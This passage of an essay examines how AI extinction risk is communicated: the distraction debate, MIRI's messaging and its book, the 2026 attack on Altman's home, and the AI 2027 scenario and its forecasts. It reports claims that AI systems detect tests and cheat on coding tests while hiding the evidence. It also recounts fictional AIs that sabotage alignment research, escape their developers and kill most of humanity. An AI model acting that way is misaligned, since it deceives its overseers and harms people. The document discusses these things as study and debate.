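The campaigners denied that they were asking anyone to choose between present and future dangers. The Future of Life Institute said in its FAQs that the two were "not mutually exclusive challenges", and listed its support for the EU's AI Act and for action against misleading claims about AI. The Center for AI Safety's press release mentioned misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, but far fewer people saw it than saw the one-sentence statement.

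*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes the objection premise by premise. One premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then crowd out work on present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, and the investment made people worry about extinction. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present harms. That is a criticism of those executives' conduct, and it doesn't apply to a researcher who warns about extinction while supporting regulation.

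### Testing the objection on readers

For two years almost everyone in this argument relied on intuition. In the survey experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed randomly chosen groups different messages and compared their answers. They recruited 10,800 different people online in three rounds between February and June 2024. The first round had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

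One group read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, each with a short opening text. Another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how big their impact would be.

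The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines. An increase of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and the rest not changing. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none were true, about three would still pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, and the adjusted p-values correct for this.

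| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
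| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Nearly all the ratings for immediate harm rose slightly or stayed about the same, which suggests that the headlines didn't distract people from those harms. In every group, participants thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so.

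The second study found a drop of 0.42, which only just misses the significance threshold after adjustment. On its own, this would be decent evidence for the distraction objection, but the third study, which repeated the question with more people, found a small rise. The third study's p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so its result is hard to reconcile with a true drop as large as 0.42. The paper's title is still a bit too confident. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich only that talk of distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

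A more basic limitation of the experiment is that participants could give every danger a nine out of ten, while editors have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time. Participants also read five headlines once and answered immediately, which reveals little about the effect of reading such headlines every week for a year. By 2024, the control group had also lived through a year of extinction coverage. They still cared more about present harms, which is mildly reassuring, but nobody knows what they would have said without that coverage.

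### News coverage, laws and money

Newspapers gave a lot of space to the extinction statement and also covered its critics. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", which the philosopher Huw Price quotes and disputes in *Big bang, low bar*. Google searches for AI ethics and algorithmic bias were more common after that spring than before, although searches for autonomous weapons fell. Bender gained Twitter followers faster once extinction was in the news. The argument between famous scientists seems to have brought both sides an audience, at least for a while.

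Governments didn't drop present harms either. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Britain's AI Safety Summit, held days later, gives the objection more support, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to extinction. The organisers said other international bodies were already handling bias and misinformation. Still, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

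Funding for work on present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.1 million to the research institute Gebru founded, slightly more than in 2021, and $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In November ten American foundations promised over $200 million for similar work.

This evidence doesn't settle whether talk of extinction reduced support for work on present harms, because ChatGPT raised interest in every subject connected with AI. If funding for that work doubled but would have tripled without the talk of extinction, the talk did some damage even though funding grew. The evidence does count heavily against the more alarming predictions of 2023, in which extinction would crowd out everything else.

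### The objection in September 2026

The distraction objection returned when Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk a "highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Critics in 2023 had mostly written about biased systems, exploited workers and synthetic media, while Lennard's main examples were data centers and AI in warfare. She was also angrier than they had been about the wealth of the people giving the warnings. She mentioned the charge that such warnings are marketing, but said her argument held whatever the executives believed.

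She found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. Yet that opposition had developed during three years in which famous scientists and executives kept talking about extinction, so if the talk was a distraction, it wasn't very effective. The executives were also asking for something different by then. The 2023 statement didn't ask companies to give up anything, whereas a real slowdown would probably mean fewer new data centers. A reader commenting on Calo's essay had made much the same point in 2023, that not developing AI would also prevent the present harms.

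Lennard's argument is stronger when applied to the executives themselves. A chief executive who calls for a general slowdown but doesn't slow down can look responsible without giving anything up, and the experiments on newspaper readers can't rule that out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review published the same month, treats the objection as unresolved for similar reasons. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result for individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, regulation and which issues institutions discuss.

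Most of the people who argued in 2023 have continued to develop their positions. Hinton has since won a Nobel Prize, and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) describes the campaign of warnings he began after leaving Google. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI. LeCun left Meta at the end of that year to start a company based on his view that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. Bender co-wrote *The AI Con*, a book that disputes the industry's claims.

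Part of the Future of Life Institute's work has moved closer to its critics' concerns. In March 2026 the institute announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to protect families from AI companion apps. The partnership included training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm.

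## Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares: saying plainly that everyone would die

Hundreds of experts could sign the 2023 extinction statement partly because it left open how likely extinction was and what to do about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has definite answers to both questions. He thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and that governments should therefore stop its development worldwide. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, when almost nobody else worked on the problem. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, is its president.

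### From forum essays to *TIME*

For most of his career, Yudkowsky wrote for patient readers. From 2006 to 2009 he published hundreds of essays on how to reason well and why AI might be dangerous, many of which ended up on LessWrong, the forum he founded. He then wrote a Harry Potter novel of more than half a million words, whose hero applies the scientific method to magic. The novel brought the essays many new readers. In June 2022 he posted *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives dozens of reasons to expect alignment to fail and which a newcomer to the field would struggle to finish.

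Yudkowsky's audience grew quickly after ChatGPT came out. In February 2023 he appeared on the cryptocurrency podcast *Bankless*, in an episode the hosts titled "We're All Gonna Die". He also argued with AI researchers on Twitter, often in long threads. Altman tweeted that same February that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding. Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic, but his tweet is unusually direct testimony for the old worry that warnings about AI contribute to the race to build it.

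Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* appeared in March 2023, a week after the pause letter. He hadn't signed the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote that if anyone built superhuman AI under current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. To enforce it, he wrote, countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The next day a Fox News reporter read the prediction to the White House press secretary, and people in the room laughed.

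Some opponents soon claimed that Yudkowsky had called for "bombing datacenters". In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay from April 2026, he calls this a fabricated quote. He had meant a state enforcing a ban that the rest of the world was obeying, not "some guy with a truck bomb" attacking one datacenter while the others kept running. *TIME* had given him one day to write the piece, but he thought he had worded that part carefully. He mentioned airstrikes because countries don't enforce every treaty they sign, and because critics would otherwise have accused him of overlooking that this one might need enforcing. He also wanted governments to know the consequences in advance, since wars can start when one side misreads another's polite warnings.

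The misquotation is unfair, but the accurate version was alarming too. The article also said that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs, and even readers who understood the treaty could recoil from that.

### MIRI's communications strategy

MIRI had spent most of its history on technical alignment research, but by 2024 it was giving priority to policy and communications. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba, then its communications manager, explained how it would approach the public. MIRI's objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development everywhere, meaning work on the most capable systems. Duleba expected ordinary politics to weaken any strong bill into a useless compromise, and thought lawmakers would pass a strong enough law only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone,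 including their own children.

In the meantime, MIRI made the smaller request that governments and labs prepare an "off-switch", meaning the international agreements and controls over computing power they would need if they ever decided to halt dangerous development. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could support that without sharing the certainty MIRI is best known for.

MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they trust, particularly those with experience in national security. The general public mattered because elected officials want to please voters. MIRI didn't expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts, and didn't think it had to. It still wanted to argue with technical people, because only they could hold its claims to a high standard. That is a good reason, but it is easier to ignore criticism from people you don't think you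 need to convince.

MIRI divided its output into "rock" content, such as books and websites that stay useful for years, and "wave" content, such as social media posts and news interviews that follow events. It planned to build the rock content first. Someone might first hear of the danger in a post, look up the book, and then follow MIRI online and see regular reminders. Under this plan, a post only has to make a reader curious enough to look for the longer explanation. The effective altruists who worried about low-fidelity channels had assumed that social media would have to do more.

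Under this strategy, MIRI would leave protests to others, and it wouldn't build demonstrations of frightening AI behaviour, partly because it thought the most worrying abilities would appear in a demonstration only when it was too late. It also didn't want to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time and energy already limited what the organisation could do, and it hoped to find another spokesperson.

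### Why not soften the message?

Duleba had heard plenty of advice to be more diplomatic and to save up credibility by not seeming weird, but MIRI rejected it. Duleba wrote that many people at other organisations agreed with MIRI in private but gave "the watered-down version of the message" in public. If this is true, a politician who hears moderate answers about AI from ten advisers will badly misjudge what they think.

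MIRI also believed that audiences can tell when a speaker is trying to manage their reactions. In a June 2025 post, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argued that listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed to mention extinction, and learn to treat the subject as odd. He thought they were more likely to respond seriously if the speaker described it like any other serious danger.

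The best argument for bluntness is that lesser dangers won't persuade officials to accept a request as large as a halt. An official who hears that AI will take jobs may reasonably propose retraining or unemployment insurance, and nobody will agree to international inspections of computer chips because of biased hiring software. An official who supports a halt for one reason and later learns that its advocates had a different one will also feel tricked, and may drop the subject.

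These arguments support saying what you believe, but they don't show that extinction is nearly certain. A researcher who thinks the chance is 10% would mislead people by announcing that everyone will die, just as MIRI's quieter friends do by leaving extinction out. Miles is also being candid when he accepts a wide range of estimates, and his skyscraper comparison suggests that near-certainty isn't necessary for the policy. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that he didn't choose his estimate for its effect on an audience.

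MIRI admitted in 2024 that it found the effects of its op-eds, podcasts and interviews hard to measure. Researchers have since run experiments comparing extinction messages with other framings.

### The book and its campaign

In May 2025, Bensinger's *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book* presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as an attempt to alarm "the widest possible audience". It was the pair's first mass-market book. Soares wrote in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that it was about 60,000 words long. That is roughly a tenth the length of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel.

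Yudkowsky and Soares start from the problem in Miles's mesa-optimizer video, that training can produce a system with goals its developers never intended. Nobody understands the hundreds of billions of numbers inside a modern AI well enough to rule this out. A superintelligence with goals even slightly different from ours would have uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, and it would be better than people at getting them. Engineers usually learn to make things safe by studying failures, but the first serious failure here would leave nobody alive to study it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the world must keep anyone from building such a system, and they would require monitoring for anyone who owns more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024.

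The campaign relied on readers to spread the book. Supporters asked one another to preorder it, since preorders count towards the first week's sales and help a book onto the bestseller lists. At one point before release, there were about 5,000 preorders. On publication day, 16 September, MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) offered reading groups discussion questions, help with running their sessions, and possibly free copies.

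*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a *New York Times* bestseller, and its Apple Books page lists it among the best books of 2025 chosen by the *New Yorker* and the *Guardian*. Even a successful book has a small audience compared with a popular video, so its larger effect probably came from the interviews and articles about it. The book's campaign website names outlets as different as NPR, Steve Bannon's *War Room* and AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Few explainers about alignment reach all three. The list doesn't show how many people were persuaded, or how many thought the title was ridiculous and stopped paying attention.

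### What reviewers thought of it

Reviewers close to the field mostly agreed that the danger was real but disliked Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty. The blogger Scott Alexander begins his *Book Review* by recalling that, while deciding which AI safety groups to fund, he asked MIRI what it had that better-connected organisations lacked. MIRI answered, "moral clarity". Alexander counts himself among the majority in AI safety who are uncertain and confused. He was less impressed by the book's fictional middle section, in which an AI called Sable escapes from its developer, because the plot depended on some convenient technical surprises.

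Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, a magazine with roots in effective altruism, found the book less coherent than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing. Her most important criticism is of the claim that humanity gets only one try. Yudkowsky used to defend this by arguing that an AI would improve itself very suddenly, so that little of what people had learned from weaker systems would still apply. Collier thought the book relied on a sudden jump without properly arguing for one. If AI improves gradually, developers can make mistakes with weak systems and fix them before building strong ones.

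Yudkowsky's 2026 essay gives an answer that holds even if progress is gradual. He argues that some methods that control a weaker AI will fail on one much smarter than people, and that a dangerous system may hide its intentions. He points out that recent AI systems usually detect when they are being tested, and that some have cheated on coding tests and then removed the evidence. Good behaviour in a test therefore becomes less reassuring as systems become more capable.

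This is a strong reason to expect trouble. Near-certainty also requires believing that almost nothing developers learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. Nobody knows yet how to measure how much will carry over, so two people can agree on nearly every fact about current AI and still give estimates of 20% and 95%.

The certainty can also alienate potential allies among machine-learning researchers. Many of them take the risk seriously but think extinction unlikely, and they may not want to be associated with a book whose title leaves no room for doubt. MIRI had expected some of this, and Duleba wrote that it might be "discounted or uninvited in the short term". Yet many scientists publicly endorsed the book, more than some at MIRI had thought possible. Schneier, who had regretted signing the 2023 statement, endorsed it as "sober but highly readable", which suggests that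 plain argument can win respect from people who reject the conclusion.

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, objected to the proposed worldwide ban. He thought that it was very unlikely to happen, that it distracted from more achievable technical and political work, and that a badly designed ban could do harm by holding back the leading companies while others caught up. MIRI thought that plenty of organisations were already pursuing moderate policies, and that discussing a drastic proposal helps even if it isn't popular. Duleba wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider respectable.

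A drastic proposal can make a modest one look reasonable, or it can make everyone who worries about AI look like a fanatic. Yudkowsky has one anecdote for the more hopeful possibility. Politicians proposing a national ban on new datacenters asked for his opinion, and he told them that a superintelligence in another country could kill them just as easily. They later added a provision against exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. He says only that his words plausibly had an effect.

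Critics outside the field were harsher. In *The Atlantic*, the science writer Adam Becker accused Yudkowsky and Soares of relying on assertion and shaky analogies instead of scientific evidence. He also thought they helped the industry by sharing its belief that godlike machines were coming. A campaign to outlaw the companies' most ambitious product seems like poor advertising for it, although Altman's tweet suggests that Yudkowsky's warnings have attracted some people to it.

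Hank Green, who makes popular science videos on YouTube, interviewed one of the book's authors for his personal channel, which gave the book a large and friendly audience. The interview apparently didn't convince Green. When The Philadelphia Inquirer later asked for his opinion, he said he took the various views of AI seriously but leaned towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

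Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was injured. About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in with a chair (Fortune, 2026). The federal complaint alleges that he had kerosene, a lighter and a document that described a plan to kill Altman, named the heads of other AI companies and referred to humanity's "impending extinction" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, 2026).

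A Substack account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, although three days after the attack the FBI said it still had work to do on that material. He had joined the public Discord server of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development. Fortune reported that he wrote there in December 2025, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." KRDO, a Colorado television station, reported that he had discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast about AI. The phrase refers to the man accused of killing the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare.

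His lawyers say he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack. They told the court that he began seeing a psychiatrist in February 2026, according to Courthouse News. At his first court appearance, one of them called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty to state charges that include attempted murder and attempted arson. San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* gives the possible sentence as 19 years to life. He also faces federal charges.

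ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) covers a hearing on 8 July. The court heard that the defendant has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which offers some defendants treatment instead of prosecution, but his lawyers weren't seeking it at that point. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial, so no trial had yet tested either side's account.

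### Who blamed whom

Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was less direct. Fortune quotes him as saying that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that putting such ideas out there has consequences. The investor Garry Tan went furthest in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, where he called the suspect a PauseAI member and the attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology built partly from books that forecast certain extinction.

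Calling him a "member" of PauseAI is misleading. The group's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he posted 34 messages on its server in about two years, had no role in the group and attended none of its events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI doesn't seem to have been hiding anything, since it also volunteered that a moderator had begun deleting his messages after the attack. The group usually does this when it bans someone, and the deletion stopped when others realised that investigators might need the messages.

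PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the attack. The institute's chief executive called it "utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). PauseAI argued that organised, peaceful campaigns make violence less likely, because frightened people with no movement to join will act alone. This is plausible, but the suspect had found PauseAI and, if the charges are true, carried out the attack anyway.

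Others made the same accusation against the industry. Gizmodo pointed out that AI executives had warned that their technology could destroy the world, partly as a sales tactic, and were now telling everyone else to calm down. This is a fair complaint about Lehane's employer, but it doesn't show that the warnings are harmless, since they could push an unstable person towards violence whoever delivers them.

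### Did the warnings cause it?

In his essay, Yudkowsky replies to the charge of incitement. He argues that a danger might be real even if believing in it drives someone to violence. He also argues that violence can't prevent extinction, because a company will replace a chief executive who quits or dies, and if a company closes, its rivals will buy the chips it would have used. In his view, shutting down 5% of AI research would only make everyone die slightly later, not save 5% of humanity. He says a ban would work only if it applied everywhere, and only governments could impose that.

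He also says that leaders of the movement should ask their followers to be peaceful, and that they do ask. He thinks nobody can reasonably expect the leaders to persuade every disturbed person who hears about AI, or expect everyone else to stay silent because the leaders might fail.

In the comments, one reader thought that Yudkowsky's argument didn't address an attacker's possible belief that removing Altman would buy time. Another suggested that an attacker might aim to frighten other executives into quitting. Yudkowsky's point about replacements answers the first idea fairly well. It is weaker against the second, although frightened executives would be more likely to hire guards than to close their companies. A third commenter had reviewed the research on protests and was 80% confident that violent ones don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do.

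None of this settles whether extinction warnings make attacks more likely, and a single attack can't settle it either. Suppose, to use invented rates, that there would be one such attack every two years on average without the warnings and one a year with them. The chance of exactly one attack in a given year would then be about 30% without the warnings and 37% with them. Those chances are so close that one attack would be only weak evidence that the warnings had raised the rate.

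There are other possible causes. If the defence is right, psychosis was one. The remark about "Luigi-ing" suggests that the suspect was thinking of a killing unrelated to AI. Mowshowitz argues in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that political violence in America has become more common in general, and that this needs an explanation other than AI. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone left a note reading "No data centers" after firing shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a new datacenter. People who oppose datacenters usually complain about noise and electricity bills rather than extinction.

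If prosecutors have described the document correctly, fear of extinction probably influenced the suspect's choice of target. That doesn't show that he would have harmed nobody if he had never heard of AI risk. A better test would compare rates of violence over many years, or between groups who had heard different messages, but attacks are fortunately too rare for that.

Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, gave perhaps the most useful response. He thought it unfair to blame the AI safety community, but accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a reason for extreme action. He said that preventing this takes continuous effort. For writers as blunt as Yudkowsky and Soares, this would mean explaining why violence can't help wherever they explain why everyone might die. Yudkowsky's explanation is several thousand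 words long, and many people who see the book's title on social media will never read it.

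## AI 2027: a dated scenario and its YouTube versions

Daniel Kokotajlo puts dates on nearly all his predictions, whereas Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to predict when somebody will build superintelligence. When Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which put shares worth millions of dollars at risk, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and makes videos about AI. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group.

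*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might go from clumsy assistant to superintelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. More than a million people, including US Vice President JD Vance, read the scenario within a few weeks of its release on 3 April 2025. Bengio recommended it but warned that "nobody has a crystal ball".

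### The plot and the numbers behind it

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that focuses on building AI that can do AI research. AI 2027 tracks the effect with a "progress multiplier", which is how many weeks of ordinary human progress on algorithms the company makes in one week. AI 2027 estimates that better algorithms provide about half of AI progress and more computing power provides the rest.

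In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5. By January 2027 a model called Agent-2 has raised it to 3, and in February Chinese spies steal a copy of the model. In March OpenBrain builds a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times human speed. The multiplier rises only to 4, because research has bottlenecks besides programming. By the end of the year AI is better than every human at every mental task.

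Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, describes the rest of the plot in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research, somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing. The AI secretly pursues its own goals, builds an economy run by robots, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, the company switches to a safer design, and humans narrowly keep control. The team thought the race ending was more likely but wrote both, partly so that readers wouldn't overestimate the team's confidence.

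The AI first spends two years building robots because, as Richards and colleagues had pointed out, it would otherwise need people to run its power stations.

The date in AI 2027 depends mainly on when the superhuman coder arrives. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that an AI can complete. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that. If the doublings kept speeding up, an AI in March 2027 could succeed 80% of the time at programming tasks that take a person years.

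The plot was only partly based on the team's forecasts. Lifland told AXRP that the team finished its forecast of computing power early and used it in the story. The forecast of dates came later, when moving the plot by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. When the project began in 2024, Kokotajlo's median was 2027, meaning he thought the event was as likely as not to happen by then. His median had moved later by the time of publication, but the story kept the 2027 date.

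### What a story adds

Lifland told AXRP that writing a story makes the danger feel more real than an abstract argument does and makes people more likely to read to the end. A concrete story also gives critics something definite to disagree with, whereas it's hard to argue with a prediction that AI will "transform society".

Each added detail makes the whole story less likely, though. The team had to choose particular goals for its misaligned AI, and Lifland recalls giving those goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than half, because keeping them alive would take very little of its resources. Several of his colleagues put that chance close to 50% when they wrote the ending in which nearly everyone dies.

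A story that leaves out everything unlikely would also be misleading. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will describe five years without any such event, although the chance of at least one is about 84%. A good scenario should therefore include some surprises, even though nobody can know which ones will happen.

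### From the page to YouTube

Aric Floyd tells the story of AI 2027 in *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a video on 80,000 Hours' YouTube channel AI in Context. Drew Spartz adapted the scenario for his channel Species as *AI 2027: A Realistic Scenario of AI Takeover*. Each video has had millions of views.

The scenario and Floyd's video treat uncertainty differently in their openings. *AI 2027* opens by predicting that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. It then calls the scenario its "best guess", describes it as one of many possible futures, and mentions both endings. Floyd starts with the same comparison, attributes it to the team, and soon tells viewers that the scenario predicts human extinction unless people make different choices. This keeps the idea of a choice, which a communicator probably most wants viewers to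 remember. Neither opening mentions that several of the forecasters thought an AI takeover might well leave people alive.

The web page raises doubts about speed partway through the scenario. A box at the end of 2026 warns that the forecast becomes much less certain from that point, and that the following year's progress could be up to five times slower or faster. Floyd leaves most of the experts' disagreement until after the story, so anyone who stops watching when the plot ends will miss it. This is understandable, since interrupting the story at its most exciting moment would lose viewers, and the channel's makers have talked about giving a script a good emotional arc.

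AI in Context wisely left the year out of its title, while Spartz kept it and added the word "realistic". The AI 2027 team can edit its web page, and has added notes about later forecasts, a faulty graph, and the difference between its most likely year and its medians. A YouTube creator can change a video's title or description but can't replace the footage, so people who watch the videos in late 2026 still hear the forecast dates from April 2025.

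### The argument over the timeline model

In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger called titotal published a long critique of the model that produced the dates. Much of it was about the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon would come faster than the one before. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all future doublings together take 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months. The time horizon then becomes infinite in a little over three years, even if today's AI can only do tasks that take a person one second. The date from a model like this depends mostly on the assumed speed-up and very little on how capable AI is now.

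Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points and that the team had changed the model in response. He also credited Peter Johnson, who had noticed problems earlier. But he thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. A flawed model can still be better than no model if readers know about the flaws, but most viewers of the videos had no way of knowing about them.

In July 2025 the team moved its forecast back by about a year and a half. It also admitted that a graph on the web page didn't show an actual run of its model. As a result, the forecast's later score depends on which curve is used. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that by the end of 2025, METR's measurements were advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve readers had originally seen. The team disclosed both numbers,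 but readers who want to judge the forecast as published should use the lower one.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had added two other ways of estimating when AI could take over programming, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

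### How the predictions have done

In February 2026 the team estimated that progress on its measurable predictions for 2025 had gone about 65% as fast as in the scenario, but the results varied widely between predictions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. The qualitative predictions did better, though some were easy and one described things that were already true at publication.

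In August 2026 the team raised its estimate to between 70 and 90%. It marked the section "China Wakes Up" as a miss, because there was no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects as the story describes.

Self-grading is an obvious weakness, so an outside assessment is useful. *AI 2027 tracker*, posted on LessWrong in April 2026, counts 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Only 14 of these were confirmed, and "on track" is partly a judgement about events that haven't happened yet. Still, this is a respectable record for such a detailed story. It is little evidence about the ending, since the AI industry could follow the predicted path for two years without AI systems turning on people.

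### The date moves away and comes back

The team's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again during 2026. The table lists the main changes. An "automated coder" is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI that a company would rather keep for research than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Forecaster | Even odds by |
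|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | AGI | Kokotajlo | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Whole team | during 2027 |

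In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute the November change mainly to a METR report on Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR investigated for 11 weeks and estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. It guessed that AI was now responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. If METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is about five months ahead of the scenario, although overall progress had been slower than in the scenario.

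Both inputs are uncertain. METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed difficulty of the tests, and it described the 80% as a guess. If the true speed-up were 1.3, AI's contribution would raise the pace to only 1.24 times the old rate. Under the team's own model, a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance. When a forecast fails that badly, its makers should revise it, but they should also be less sure of the new one. The team says it published quickly because of the urgency and may have made some errors. Kokotajlo wrote on X that he felt frightened, sad and angry.

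Other experts still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher whose median estimate for full automation is 2040. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

### The median and the date people remember

A forecaster's most likely year can be several years before the median. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, gives each of the next three years 10%, and spreads the remaining 50% over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030. The title *AI 2027* came from the most likely year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander told readers to treat the scenario as faster than the team's median but too plausible to rule out. His regular readers would have understood the distinction, but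 the scenario's web page had no prominent note about it until November 2025, after the videos had come out.

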